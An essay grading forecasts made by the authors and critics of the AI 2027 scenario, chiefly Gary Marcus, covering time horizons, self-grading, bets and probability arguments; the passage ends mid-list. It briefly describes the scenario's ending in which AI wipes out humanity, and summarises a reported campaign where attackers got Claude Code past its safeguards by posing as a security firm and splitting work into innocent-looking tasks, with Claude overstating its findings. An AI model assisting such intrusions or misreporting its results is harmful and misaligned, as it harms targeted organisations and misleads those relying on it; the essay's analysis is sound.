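# How the forecasts of AI 2027's critics fared in 2025 and 2026

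## What AI 2027 predicted and how its critics can be scored

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario that describes, with dates, how artificial intelligence might develop from the middle of 2025 to the end of 2027. In it, a leading American company builds AI that is good at programming, uses it to do AI research, and by the end of 2027 has superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms every human at every task. The scenario has two endings, one in which the company slows down and another in which it races on and the AI wipes out humanity by the middle of 2030.

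Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the AI Futures Project to write AI 2027. He worked on it with Eli Lifland, a forecaster who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative; Thomas Larsen, who had founded the Center for AI Policy; and Romeo Dean, who was finishing a computer science degree at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander, who described his part-time volunteer role in *Introducing AI 2027*, rewrote the group's material as a story. The group ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people before publishing on 3 April 2025.

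The scenario soon had readers far outside the field, including JD Vance, the US vice president, who referred to it in an interview that May. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a long-standing critic of language models, called it a work of fiction, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), which relayed reporting by The Guardian. Many who rejected the scenario made their own forecasts. Some expected agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, using tools such as a browser) to stay unreliable. Others expected language models to stop improving much, firms to adopt them slowly, or employment to hold up. Kokotajlo and his co-authors had invited such forecasts by offering prizes for the best rival scenarios, on the grounds that public disagreement would "make it possible to evaluate years later who was right".

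### The dated claims

The scenario's leading company is a fictional one, OpenBrain, which stands for whichever real firm is ahead. These are the main claims up to the end of 2026 that an outsider could at least try to check:

| Period | What the AI can do | What happens around it |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Coding agents take instructions over Slack or Teams and sometimes save hours or days. Agents are "in practice unreliable". The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, reaches 85%. | Companies advertise agents as personal assistants, but few people use them. The best cost hundreds of dollars a month. |
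| Late 2025 | OpenBrain's public model, Agent-0, took 10^27 arithmetic operations to train; new data centres will allow 10^28. Agent-1, still internal, is good at hacking and at helping with AI research. | Rivals trail OpenBrain by three to nine months. Its revenue runs at $18 billion a year. |
| Early 2026 | With Agent-1, OpenBrain improves its algorithms 50% faster than it would without AI. Agent-1 still fails at simple long tasks, such as a video game it has not played before. | OpenBrain releases Agent-1. Several rival models, one with open weights, match or beat Agent-0. |
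| Mid-2026 | The best Chinese models are about six months behind. | China, with about 12% of the world's AI computing power, nationalises its AI research and starts to pool its companies' work. |
| Late 2026 | OpenBrain releases a model ten times cheaper than Agent-1. | AI takes some jobs and creates others. The market for junior programmers is in turmoil, US stocks have risen 30% in the year, and 10,000 people protest in Washington. |

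The 50% in the row for early 2026 means that a week of research with AI yields as much algorithmic progress as a week and a half without it, including time spent waiting for experiments to run. The figure covers only better methods, to which AI 2027 attributes about half of AI progress, and not the other half, which comes from more computing power.

Alongside its story, AI 2027 gives figures for 2026 as a whole, including $35 billion of revenue for OpenBrain and $1 trillion of global capital spending on AI. The authors later restated the revenue figure as $55 billion "annualized" by the end of the year. The two numbers are compatible because the larger one is a run rate, a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, and a fast-growing company ends the year with a run rate well above its revenue for that year.

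*AI 2027* separates its forecasts through the end of 2026 from its later ones. The earlier forecasts mostly extend straight trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. In the scenario, AI starts to speed up AI research substantially in 2027, and *AI 2027* says this stretch might run up to five times slower or faster than described. Events up to December 2026 therefore provide the weakest test of the part people argue about most, including the forecast of superintelligence.

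The authors did not all expect superhuman AI in 2027. A note they added to the website in November 2025 explained that 2027 had been their modal year, the single most likely one, while their medians were "somewhat longer". A median is the date by which a forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not. It falls later than the mode here because an invention can arrive decades late but cannot arrive before today, which gives the distribution a long late tail. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the writing began and had moved to 2028 by publication. Lifland's was later. He recalled in a subsequent AI Futures Project update that his median for a superhuman coder, the milestone that opens the scenario's takeoff, was 2030, even though the group's forecasting model gave December 2028.

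### What a time horizon measures

Nearly every dispute about the scenario involves a measure called the time horizon. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems, sorts tasks by how long they take a skilled human and measures how often a model succeeds on tasks of each length. The time horizon is the length at which the success rate falls to a chosen level, usually 50% or 80%. A model with a 50% horizon of four hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours, though the model may need only minutes. Its 80% horizon is shorter, perhaps well under an hour, because it reaches that success rate only on easier tasks.

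The choice of tasks affects a time horizon at least as much as the choice of success rate. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the 50% horizon on software tasks with easily checked results at around 20 times the figure for METR's set. On randomly chosen work inside AI companies, the horizon is a half to a third as long as on METR's set. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam argued from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that horizons on real work lag far behind the scenario and that the gap is widening. Sceptics and enthusiasts can therefore both quote accurate time horizons for very different kinds of work.

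### The authors' grades for their own forecast

On 12 February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). They concluded that quantitative measures had moved at roughly 65% of the predicted pace and that most qualitative predictions were on schedule.

The 65% is a pace multiplier. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated how fast each of 15 quantities had moved relative to the scenario, so that 100% means on schedule and 50% means half as fast. Averaging within each category (computing power, revenue and so on) and then across categories gave between 58% and 66%, depending on the kind of average. Pooling all 15 predictions with equal weight gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The pooled figures are higher because 7 of the 15 predictions concern computing power, where growth was mostly on pace.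 Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the lower figure because their main uncertainty had always been how much capability a given amount of computing power would produce, and capability can be observed directly. That seems the right choice for anyone who wants to know whether AI is improving as fast as the scenario predicted.

Dividing the predicted intervals by the multiplier gives new dates. The takeoff begins around January 2027, 21 months after April 2025. At 65% of the pace, those 21 months become about 32, which moves the start to late 2027. Superintelligence moves from the end of 2027 to mid-2029. The authors then allowed for slower growth in computing power and research staff, which pushed the start of the takeoff to mid-2028 and the end to mid-2030.

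The single measures differ a great deal:

- On SWE-bench Verified the authors had predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which is about a fifth of the predicted gain.
- OpenAI's run rate reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly above the $18 billion in the scenario. Its valuation lagged: $500 billion in October, a level the scenario has in June.
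- The speed-up that AI gives to AI software research was behind, mostly because the authors had come to think that they had set its starting value for early 2025 too high.

The grade for the 80% time horizon depends on which curve counts as the prediction. The graph that AI 2027 shared in April 2025 contained an error. Progress ran at 0.66 times the pace shown in that graph and 1.04 times the pace in a central run of the model behind it. Readers who hold forecasters to what they published will use the 0.66 figure.

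The qualitative predictions take more judgment to score. Lifland and Kokotajlo conceded that the race between the top American companies was closer than in the scenario, with a gap of zero to two months. They left open whether the scenario was right that 2025 would have no incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, except ones that users provoked. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began calling itself "MechaHitler", and users had provoked only some of that behaviour.

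All these grades come from the people who made the forecast. They chose the measures, estimated outcomes where no public figure exists, and decided how to average the results. To their credit, they published the individual resolutions in a spreadsheet and led with the less flattering total. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an earlier assessment by an outsider, was more generous. It judged progress to be only about one month behind the scenario at the end of September 2025 and called every prediction for August essentially realised, which is hard to reconcile with the SWE-bench score.

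### The later revisions

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the group's estimate of the pace of real events to 70–90% of the scenario's speed in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They calculated that at 75%, an "automated coder" would arrive in mid-2027. They define this as AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

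Part of the rise from 65% may come from a change in what they counted. They dropped the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including SWE-bench, and the computing-power predictions for late 2025. Dropping the benchmarks removed a bad miss, but dropping the computing-power predictions removed some successes, so the net effect is hard to guess. They also marked the whole mid-2026 section, "China Wakes Up", as more of a miss, because they had seen no sign that Beijing had merged the country's AI projects. The section's details were more accurate, with Chinese models trailing by about seven months on one capability index, compared with six in the story.

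The AI Futures Project's own timelines also shifted, becoming later over the course of 2025 and then earlier from April 2026, when its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) appeared. The largest shift followed on 10 November. METR had just estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was multiplying the overall pace of progress by 1.7, which would put this one measure five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They now expect an AI in 2027 that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers.

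This concerns one company and one variable, so it is not a new grade for the scenario as a whole. METR would not have been surprised by a true pace anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one. Outsiders cannot check the estimate. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, even the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who agrees with the direction of the update, puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

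### Three questions for a counter-forecast

A counter-forecast is a checkable prediction by someone who rejects the AI 2027 account. Its score depends on whether it gave a date, how it compared with what happened, and whether Kokotajlo and his co-authors had predicted anything different.

A forecast like "the hype will fade" cannot be scored, because it has neither a deadline nor a measure. The date a critic made a forecast matters as well as its deadline, because 2026 was much easier to foresee in December 2025 than in April 2025, when AI 2027 came out.

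A clearly worded forecast can still be hard to score. The authors' worst miss in their August grading was a survey measure of how much AI is on the public's mind. The survey showed no rise, but they believe AI is on people's minds far more than a year before and wonder whether they chose the wrong measure. They may have, but anyone who accepts that excuse should be equally lenient with a critic whose benchmark turned out to be poor.

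Commentators often overlook whether the two sides actually disagreed. Many critics predicted that the agents of 2025 would be unreliable, and they were broadly right. But AI 2027 predicted this too, describing the agents of mid-2025 as "impressive in theory", "in practice unreliable", and famous for bungling tasks in funny ways. These critics deserve credit for being right, but they did no better than Kokotajlo on this point.

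What separates the sides is a discriminating prediction, one to which they give clearly different probabilities. The likelihood ratio expresses how much an outcome counts:

likelihood ratio = P(outcome, if the critic is right) ÷ P(outcome, if AI 2027 is right)

The odds a reader should give the critic afterwards are the odds they gave beforehand multiplied by this ratio. In an invented example, a critic puts 95% on agents being unreliable in 2025 and AI 2027 puts 90% on it. If agents do turn out to be unreliable, the ratio is 1.06, and a reader who began undecided, at 50%, should move to 51% in the critic's favor.

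Suppose the question is whether a superhuman coder will exist by the end of 2027. The critic puts 95% on no, and an AI 2027 author with a median in 2028 might put 55% on no. If no such coder appears, the ratio of their probabilities is about 1.7, and an undecided reader's confidence in the critic rises from 50% to 63%. If one does appear, the critic had given that outcome 5% and the author 45%, a ratio of one to nine, and the reader's confidence in the critic falls to 10%. A superhuman coder would therefore hurt the critic's standing much more than the lack of one would help it.

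The example also shows that how much a critic disagrees depends on whose forecast is used for comparison. "No superhuman coder in 2027" directly contradicts the story as written, but it is hardly a disagreement with Lifland, whose median in April 2025 was 2030.

AI 2027's critics doubt different things. Some have offered bets whose terms show what they doubt. Researchers and engineers have argued that agents will remain unreliable, that language models are close to a plateau, or that AI barely speeds up programming and research. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold that AI is a "normal technology" that will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. The AI Futures Project lists a November 2025 essay on the common ground between their view and AI 2027's. Economists have made forecasts about jobs, and several forecasting panels expect advanced AI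 much later than AI 2027 does. Marcus differs somewhat from the others because he has published numbered predictions for a given year and later scored them.

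## Gary Marcus's dated predictions for 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, three months before AI 2027 appeared, Marcus published *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, a list of what he expected by the end of the year. He made 17 of the predictions with high confidence, six with medium and two with low. He was responding to Elon Musk's guess that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025, but the list also shows how far his expectations for the year differed from Kokotajlo's.

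All 25 predictions share a deadline, so the first scoring question comes down to whether each one had a usable measure. Few did.

### The high-confidence predictions

| Prediction for 2025 | Clear measure? | Did it hold? | What AI 2027 expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across the board | Only with an agreed definition | Yes | The same |
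| No single system solves more than four of the ten tasks in a bet between Marcus and Brundage | Yes | Yes | Not addressed |
| AI models bring in modest profits or none, while chip makers do well | Loose | Yes, by Marcus's account | Revenue figures, but no profits |
| US consumers get very little protection from regulation, and much of the world looks to Europe for guidance | No | Yes for the US; arguable for Europe | The US government "wakes up" only in early 2027 |
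| AI safety institutes give advice but have little legal power | Yes | Yes | Not addressed |
| Unreliability, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and reasoning errors persist (three predictions) | No | Yes | The same, at least for agents |
| Agents get endless hype but stay far from reliable, except perhaps in narrow uses | No | Yes, with programming as the main exception | The same |
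| No humanoid robot comes close to Rosie, the robot maid in *The Jetsons* | Loose | Yes | Not addressed |
| OpenAI previews products months before most people can use them | Loose | Yes for its model o3, which took about four months | Not addressed |
| AI replaces few radiologists, if any | Loose | Yes | Not addressed |
| Fully driverless cars stay in a modest number of cities | Loose | Yes | Not addressed |
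| Copyright lawsuits continue | Yes | Yes | Not addressed |
| Power consumption rises, and few AI companies disclose theirs | Partly | Yes for consumption | The same for consumption |
| AI replaces less than 10% of the workforce | Yes | Yes | The same |

The table covers 16 predictions. The seventeenth renewed three forecasts that Marcus had made in December 2024, an hour before OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers.

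At the end of 2025 Marcus counted 16 of the 17 as correct. He did not say which one was wrong, and the answer is not obvious. It may have been one that made more than one claim, such as the prediction on regulation, which required both that Washington do little and that the world increasingly follow Europe's lead.

An independent check supports part of this score. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor, who grades AI predictions every year, rated the forecast about the ten tasks correct, judging that AI could perhaps pass the reading-comprehension task but not any four of the ten. Most of the forecasts for 2025 that she graded had expected too much of AI. One enthusiast, for example, predicted that the agent Manus would be good enough within six months to replace half of all white-collar jobs. Taylor warned that people who make striking short-term predictions tend to be those who expect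 striking progress, so her sample probably makes a sceptic look more accurate by comparison. Even so, Marcus did better than many people forecasting at the same time.

His score is much weaker evidence against AI 2027. Kokotajlo and his co-authors shared eight of the 16 expectations in the table: no AGI, little action from Washington, the three kinds of persistent error, unreliable agents, rising power consumption and few lost jobs. They did not address the other eight. Scott Alexander's summary in *Introducing AI 2027* had agents improving only gradually through 2025 and 2026, then giving AI research a substantial boost in 2027. Someone who fully accepted AI 2027 could have agreed with nearly all of Marcus's high-confidence predictions, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

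### The medium- and low-confidence predictions

The real disagreements are among the eight predictions about which Marcus was less sure.

| Prediction for 2025 | Confidence | Did it hold? | What AI 2027 expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No company gains a lasting technical advantage; US and Chinese models converge, and some European ones catch up | Medium | Yes among US companies; doubtful for China and Europe | A leader three to nine months ahead of its rivals |
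| Few companies and even fewer consumers adopt o3 at wide scale | Medium | Hard to score, since OpenAI brought out GPT-5 in August | Not addressed |
| Companies experiment with AI but are tentative about large-scale production use | Medium | Partly | Many companies fit agents into their work |
| Valuations of major AI companies could start to fall | Medium | No | Rising valuations |
| OpenAI's video generator Sora still has trouble with physics | Medium | Probably | Not addressed |
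| Neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and symbols, becomes much more prominent | Medium | Partly; Marcus himself wrote that it was "starting to rise" | Not addressed |
| A large-scale cyberattack in which generative AI plays an important causal role | Low | Yes, with some doubt about scale | A model that is good at hacking |
| No "GPT-5 level" model, meaning a huge leap across the board by community consensus | Low | Disputed | A public model trained with 50 times GPT-4's computing power |

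Marcus predicted competition between American companies more accurately than AI 2027 did. In the scenario, the leader's advantage compounds because a better model produces better training data and research ideas for the next one. This should have started to separate OpenBrain from its rivals by late 2025, but OpenAI and several rivals were at about the same level. *AI in 2025* treats this as weak evidence that AI-generated data and AI-assisted research were not yet giving any company a compounding lead. The evidence does seem weak, since rivals might also keep up by copying each other's methods. Marcus's prediction was less accurate about China, because Chinese models trailed by several months, much as they did in AI 2027.

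Marcus has been far better at forecasting what AI models will fail to do than how investors will value the companies that make them. He was wrong about valuations, and AI 2027 was right about their direction, though too early on the timing. In the same post he admitted that he had been "flat out wrong about investors" in 2024. He had doubted that OpenAI would raise another large round, and it then raised one at a valuation above $150 billion. By October 2025 its valuation was $500 billion. His wording was cautious ("could well be the year"), and he added that markets can stay irrational for a long time. That is true, but it also means that investors could not act on his prediction.

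The cyberattack prediction is Marcus's best result relative to his stated confidence. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how attackers used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security firm and split the job into small tasks that each looked innocent.

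Humans chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting a network to breaking into it. Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In an example from Anthropic's full report, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. If this account is accurate, AI clearly played an important causal role. It is more debatable whether the attack was "large-scale", as Anthropic calls it. Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded, and the main evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells Claude and could see only what Claude did.

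The same campaign supports Marcus's high-confidence prediction about hallucinations. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check what it told them. It still helped them break into real organisations. Marcus had predicted both the unreliability and the attack. AI 2027 included a model with strong hacking skills by late 2025, so the two forecasts were similar here too.

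### Habryka's inversion test

Marcus's scoring of his own predictions had already been challenged. In March 2024 he posted seven predictions for that year, and later judged all seven "pretty much right on the money", with a possible caveat about o3. At Marcus's request, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, graded them again. Habryka wrote out the opposite of each prediction and asked which version fitted events better. This comparison makes the grader decide what would have counted as failure, which helps because a vague forecast can seem true after almost any year.

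Habryka arrived at 3.25 points out of seven, and thought that four or, at a stretch, five would also be reasonable:

- He gave full marks for price wars and for the lack of a robust solution to hallucinations, and 0.8 for the prediction that no company would have much of a "moat", a lasting advantage over competitors.
- Marcus had expected seven to ten models at the level of GPT-4. The opposite is fewer than seven or more than ten. Habryka counted over 20, using data on training compute from the research group Epoch AI, and gave 0.35.
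- "No massive advance (no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5)" got nothing, because 2024 brought the first reasoning models.
- "Modest lasting corporate adoption" also got nothing. Habryka thought that firms were taking up AI about as fast as any technology in US history.
- Modest profits, split among seven to ten companies, got 0.1, largely because the chip maker Nvidia was earning so much.

Marcus called this an incredibly uncharitable reading. He was most annoyed about GPT-5, because he had taken a risk by naming an explicit yardstick and OpenAI had not met it. His objection has some merit, and half a point would be fairer than none. In January 2024 a prediction market put the chance of GPT-5 arriving within the year at 76%. But he had also allowed for a disappointing GPT-5, and his main claim was that there would be no massive advance of any kind.

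Marcus was also right about profits. He meant companies that build models, and his 2025 list explicitly excludes chip makers. On adoption, he replied that many corporations had tried AI, but that a proof of concept is not adoption.

Habryka's test also works on the 2025 list. Marcus predicted that a lack of reliability would "continue to haunt" generative AI. The opposite prediction is that AI would become reliable enough for errors to stop being a serious problem. Marcus's version plainly fits 2025 better, but hardly anyone was predicting the opposite. The test can identify wrong forecasts, but a forecast too safe to be informative also passes, so it matters what the other side expected. A reader of Marcus's list mocked this looseness by rewriting the list as an optimist would, turning "no more than four" of the tasks into up to four tasks that a single system could solve in 2025.

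The prediction that companies would be tentative about putting AI into large-scale production is harder to score. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, reported that no equivalent of the coding agents Claude Code and Codex had emerged for other kinds of work. In one of his examples, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spent 14 minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu. Marcus's prediction therefore fits most office work, but the opposite prediction, that many companies would put AI into large-scale production with confidence, fits programming much better. Marcus could answer that even heavy spending on AI includes many pilot projects. His prediction seems to deserve about half a point.

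### Marcus's case against AI 2027

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario* (May 2025), Marcus liked the scenario's aim of getting people to take AI's risks seriously, and he accepted its description of stumbling agents in mid-2025. He disagreed with its forecast for the end of that year, when OpenBrain has Agent-1, a model that is "great at helping with AI research". Marcus thought it a long shot that reliable agents would truly advance AI research by then. He wrote that systems of this type were far more likely to stay in a "just a demo, still being debugged" phase "for years".

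Both claims contradict AI 2027, unlike most of Marcus's January list. His long shot held up well. Agents were still unreliable at the end of 2025, and Lifland and Kokotajlo themselves graded AI's speed-up of AI software research as behind schedule. Whether agents had "truly" advanced research by then depends on what counts as "truly", since programmers at AI companies were already using them.

The claim about years of demos has fared badly. Claude Code and Codex were already products in 2025. METR's November 2026 estimate that progress at Anthropic had sped up is also evidence against the claim, though outsiders cannot verify the estimate. Even the low end of METR's range, 1.3 times the old pace, would be hard to explain if research agents were still only demos.

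Marcus's dated predictions reflect his objection that AI 2027 names a series of ever better systems without explaining how anyone builds them. Agent-2, for example, improves by training day and night on synthetic data, which AI generates. Marcus agreed that this works for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. He saw no way to do it for questions such as how a 30% tariff would affect the world economy, because nobody can verify the data.

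This is a serious objection to forecasts of AI that is good at everything. It is weaker against the scenario's opening steps, which need AI to be good at programming and at experiments on AI, where results can often be checked. The two sides disagree about whether progress in those areas would carry over to others. Marcus granted that the appendix to AI 2027 makes a decent argument that superhuman coding might arrive by 2027, but he considered superhuman coding only one of many requirements.

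Marcus was also less certain about the longer term than his tone suggests. He wrote that AI 2027 almost certainly underestimates the time left before AGI, "by years if not decades". In the same essay he highly doubted that AGI would arrive within three years, but could not promise that it would not arrive within ten. His view does not rule out Lifland's median forecast of 2030 for a superhuman coder.

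### Eight steps at 5% each

Marcus's best-known argument against the scenario is a multiplication. He described AI 2027 as a house of long shots and supposed, "generously", that it needs eight of them to come true, each with a probability of 5%. If they are independent, the chance that all eight come true is

0.05^8 ≈ 3.9 × 10^−11,

or about 4 in 100 billion. He concluded that the chance of the scenario's dark ending within a decade, with humanlike pets in place of people, was indistinguishable from zero.

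The calculation rests on the sound principle that each added detail makes a story less probable, though it often makes the story feel more convincing. Marcus cited the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose subjects thought a woman called Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. AI 2027 has so many details that nobody should expect all of them to come true.

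The number itself depends almost entirely on the assumption of independence, which Marcus made "for simplicity". Events are independent if learning that one has happened tells you nothing about the others. The steps in AI 2027 are not like that, because each helps to cause the next: OpenBrain uses Agent-1 to build Agent-2. Marcus says as much when he objects that everything later in the story rests on the early long shots. The correct formula multiplies conditional probabilities:

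P(all eight) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × P(step 8, given steps 1 to 7)

In an extreme case, each step has a 5% chance, but the steps are so closely linked that either all of them happen or none do. The chance of all eight is then 5%, more than a billion times Marcus's figure.

The 5% is also questionable. Marcus never lists the eight steps, though he mentions several candidates, including a solution to unreliability, new ways for AI to store its thoughts, and people who give up without a fight. For superhuman coding by 2027, he reported that one of the three forecasts in AI 2027's appendix gave at least a 50% chance. He is free to disagree with that forecast, but 5% is then his own opinion and not a generous concession. The total changes enormously with the number chosen:

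| Chance of each step, given that the earlier ones happened | Chance of all eight |
|---|---|
| 5% | about 4 in 100 billion |
| 50% | 0.4% |
| 75% | 10% |
| 90% | 43% |

At 50%, the scenario is still very unlikely, but about 100 million times more likely than Marcus calculated. His argument cannot show which row is right, and that is most of what he and Kokotajlo disagree about.

Another problem is that Marcus gives two accounts of what happens when a step fails. He writes that a missed step moves the timeline back, and a few sentences later that the entire scenario "falls apart". If a coding agent arrives a year late, the steps that depend on it will probably come later too, and there is no reason to multiply by 5%. Other steps determine whether the dark ending happens at all. It never happens if AI systems don't acquire goals that conflict with ours, or if governments stop the race. Multiplying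 probabilities makes sense for those steps, but for the technical ones a forecaster should estimate delays.

So far, a missed step has meant a delay, sometimes a temporary one. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded AI's contribution to research as behind schedule, but in November the group estimated that it was ahead of schedule at Anthropic.

The product is only the probability of one path on one set of dates. AI could become superintelligent without several of the inventions that AI 2027 describes, or in 2032 instead of 2027. Marcus's argument is a good reason not to treat the story as a literal prediction, but it does not show that superintelligence, or a disaster caused by it, has a negligible chance of occurring within ten years.

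### The predictions for 2026

At the end of 2025 Marcus published a shorter list of predictions for 2026. He expected it to be less accurate than the previous one, for what he called a happy reason: researchers had become more open to new ideas, which might lead to real progress. This is modest, but it also means that if the predictions fail, he can say he expected that.

Marcus predicted that there would be no AGI in 2026 or 2027. His 2026 prediction has held by the standards of AI 2027's authors, who in November were still forecasting 2027 for an AI that a company would prefer to the best human researchers. They had never expected AGI in 2026 either, and Marcus wrote that few people would disagree with him by then. His 2027 prediction is much bolder and directly contradicts the scenario.

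Marcus predicted that household robots would be "all demo and very little product", naming Tesla's Optimus and Figure's robots. He gave no number, so a few thousand clumsy machines in wealthy homes could count for or against him. A fair score would require a count of the robots that do housework for paying customers without a remote human operator. No count would distinguish his forecast from Kokotajlo's, because AI 2027 puts its robot boom after superintelligence arrives.

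Marcus wrote that people would come to know 2025 as the year of the "peak bubble", when Wall Street began to lose confidence in generative AI. That forecast was wrong. AI 2027, by contrast, has US stocks rising by 30% in 2026. But Marcus added that valuations "may go up before they fall" and set no date for the fall, so a boom in 2026 would not refute him, and a crash as late as 2029 might seem to vindicate him.

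He also expected a growing backlash against generative AI, which would make AI an issue in the midterm elections of November 2026 for the first time. AI 2027 also has a backlash in late 2026, with 10,000 protesters in Washington. A reader of Marcus's post doubted that voters were paying that much attention. The survey in the AI Futures Project's August grading gives this doubt some support, because it found no rise in how much AI was on the public's mind. An issue can still matter in particular races without ranking high in a national survey, and Marcus did not say how many races it would have to affect for his prediction to be correct.

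## Bets offered by skeptics and what their terms reveal

Marcus has also put money behind some of his forecasts, as have several other people who doubt that advanced AI is close. Unlike many of the predictions on his lists, a bet has to have an agreed measure. Its odds also carry information, because a bettor gains on average only if

P(winning) > own stake ÷ (own stake + other side's stake).

Someone who risks $3 to win $1 should be more than 75% confident of winning. This is only a minimum, because a bettor who is 99% confident would accept the same terms.

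### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Marcus's most detailed bet is with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027*, which they published on 30 December 2024, lists ten tasks. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus donates $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it can't, Brundage donates $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

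On average, Brundage gains only if his chance of winning is above 20,000/22,000, or about 91%, and Marcus gains if it is below that. Marcus could have taken the bet while believing that AI would probably pass, so readers can infer almost nothing about his own estimate. The two men attributed the odds to Brundage's strong confidence and advised readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from them.

Even the 91% may slightly overstate Brundage's confidence. Both men pledged to donate their own sums whoever wins, so the bet decides only who picks the charities, and losing money to a good cause hurts less than simply losing it. In January 2025, 54 people forecasting on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance. If they were right, Brundage's expected loss was about $16,000.

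The rules are more favorable to Brundage than the list of tasks is. A panel of judges will decide whether each task is technically feasible at modest cost, which Marcus and Brundage put at about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. A task can count even if no company has built a product for it. The AI may be somewhat tailored to each task, but ten entirely separate systems would not qualify. The judges may take months, so the result might not come until well into 2028.

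They have not ruled on anything yet. The right-hand column below is an informal assessment of where each task stands in late 2026.

| Task | Assessment in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes, and answer questions about it | Probably feasible, though judges may struggle to test whether an AI knows when to laugh |
| Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text | Probably feasible; Taylor thought AI could perhaps do this in 2025 |
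| Write biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without inventing facts | Within reach if the AI checks each claim against a source |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Uncertain, because "almost any" is a demanding standard |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Probably feasible, since software can look up every citation |
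| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Uncertain; the length is less of an obstacle than "bug-free" |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human help | Doubtful |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human help | Doubtful |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human help | Uncertain, and partly a question of whether a mathematical result would count |
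| Turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check | Probably feasible for many proofs, but the proposed test requires success on 20 papers out of 20 |

Brundage wins only if AI completes at least eight of the ten tasks, and three of them demand work of Pulitzer, Oscar or Nobel calibre. AI must therefore complete at least one of those three. If it fails the book and screenplay tasks, it must complete all eight others, including the uncertain ones in the table. With a year left, Marcus seems more likely to win.

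The AI that AI 2027 describes in the scenario's final months would presumably pass all ten tasks. But the scenario's authors had no reason to take Brundage's side of the bet, because their medians for the key milestones were 2028 or later. Even a reader who thought the scenario had a 50% chance of coming true on time, and that AI would have no chance of passing otherwise, would expect to lose $9,000 on Brundage's terms. If Marcus wins, he will have beaten someone considerably more confident about 2027 than Kokotajlo was.

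### Bets due by the end of 2026

Marcus made his boldest offer to Musk, challenging him on X over Musk's guess that smarter-than-human AI would arrive by the end of 2025. An investor, Damion Hankejh, then offered to raise the stake to $10 million, and Marcus asked Musk whether he would accept in an open letter, *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) had already tried to get Musk to bet on the future of AI in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. There is no sign that Musk accepted either offer.

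Marcus would have won the bet about 2025. Kokotajlo and his co-authors would gladly have taken the same side, since they did not expect such AI in 2025 either. The outcome is evidence against Musk's forecast but not against AI 2027.

Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu made a bet in 2022 that went badly for the sceptics. They were answering a post that put more than 30% on AI reaching extremely dangerous levels within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, listed seven milestones and offered even odds that no more than one would occur by 1 January 2026. They also offered a version for 2030, in which the other side had to risk three dollars to win one. The milestones included:

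- more than 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic fields
- more than 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator
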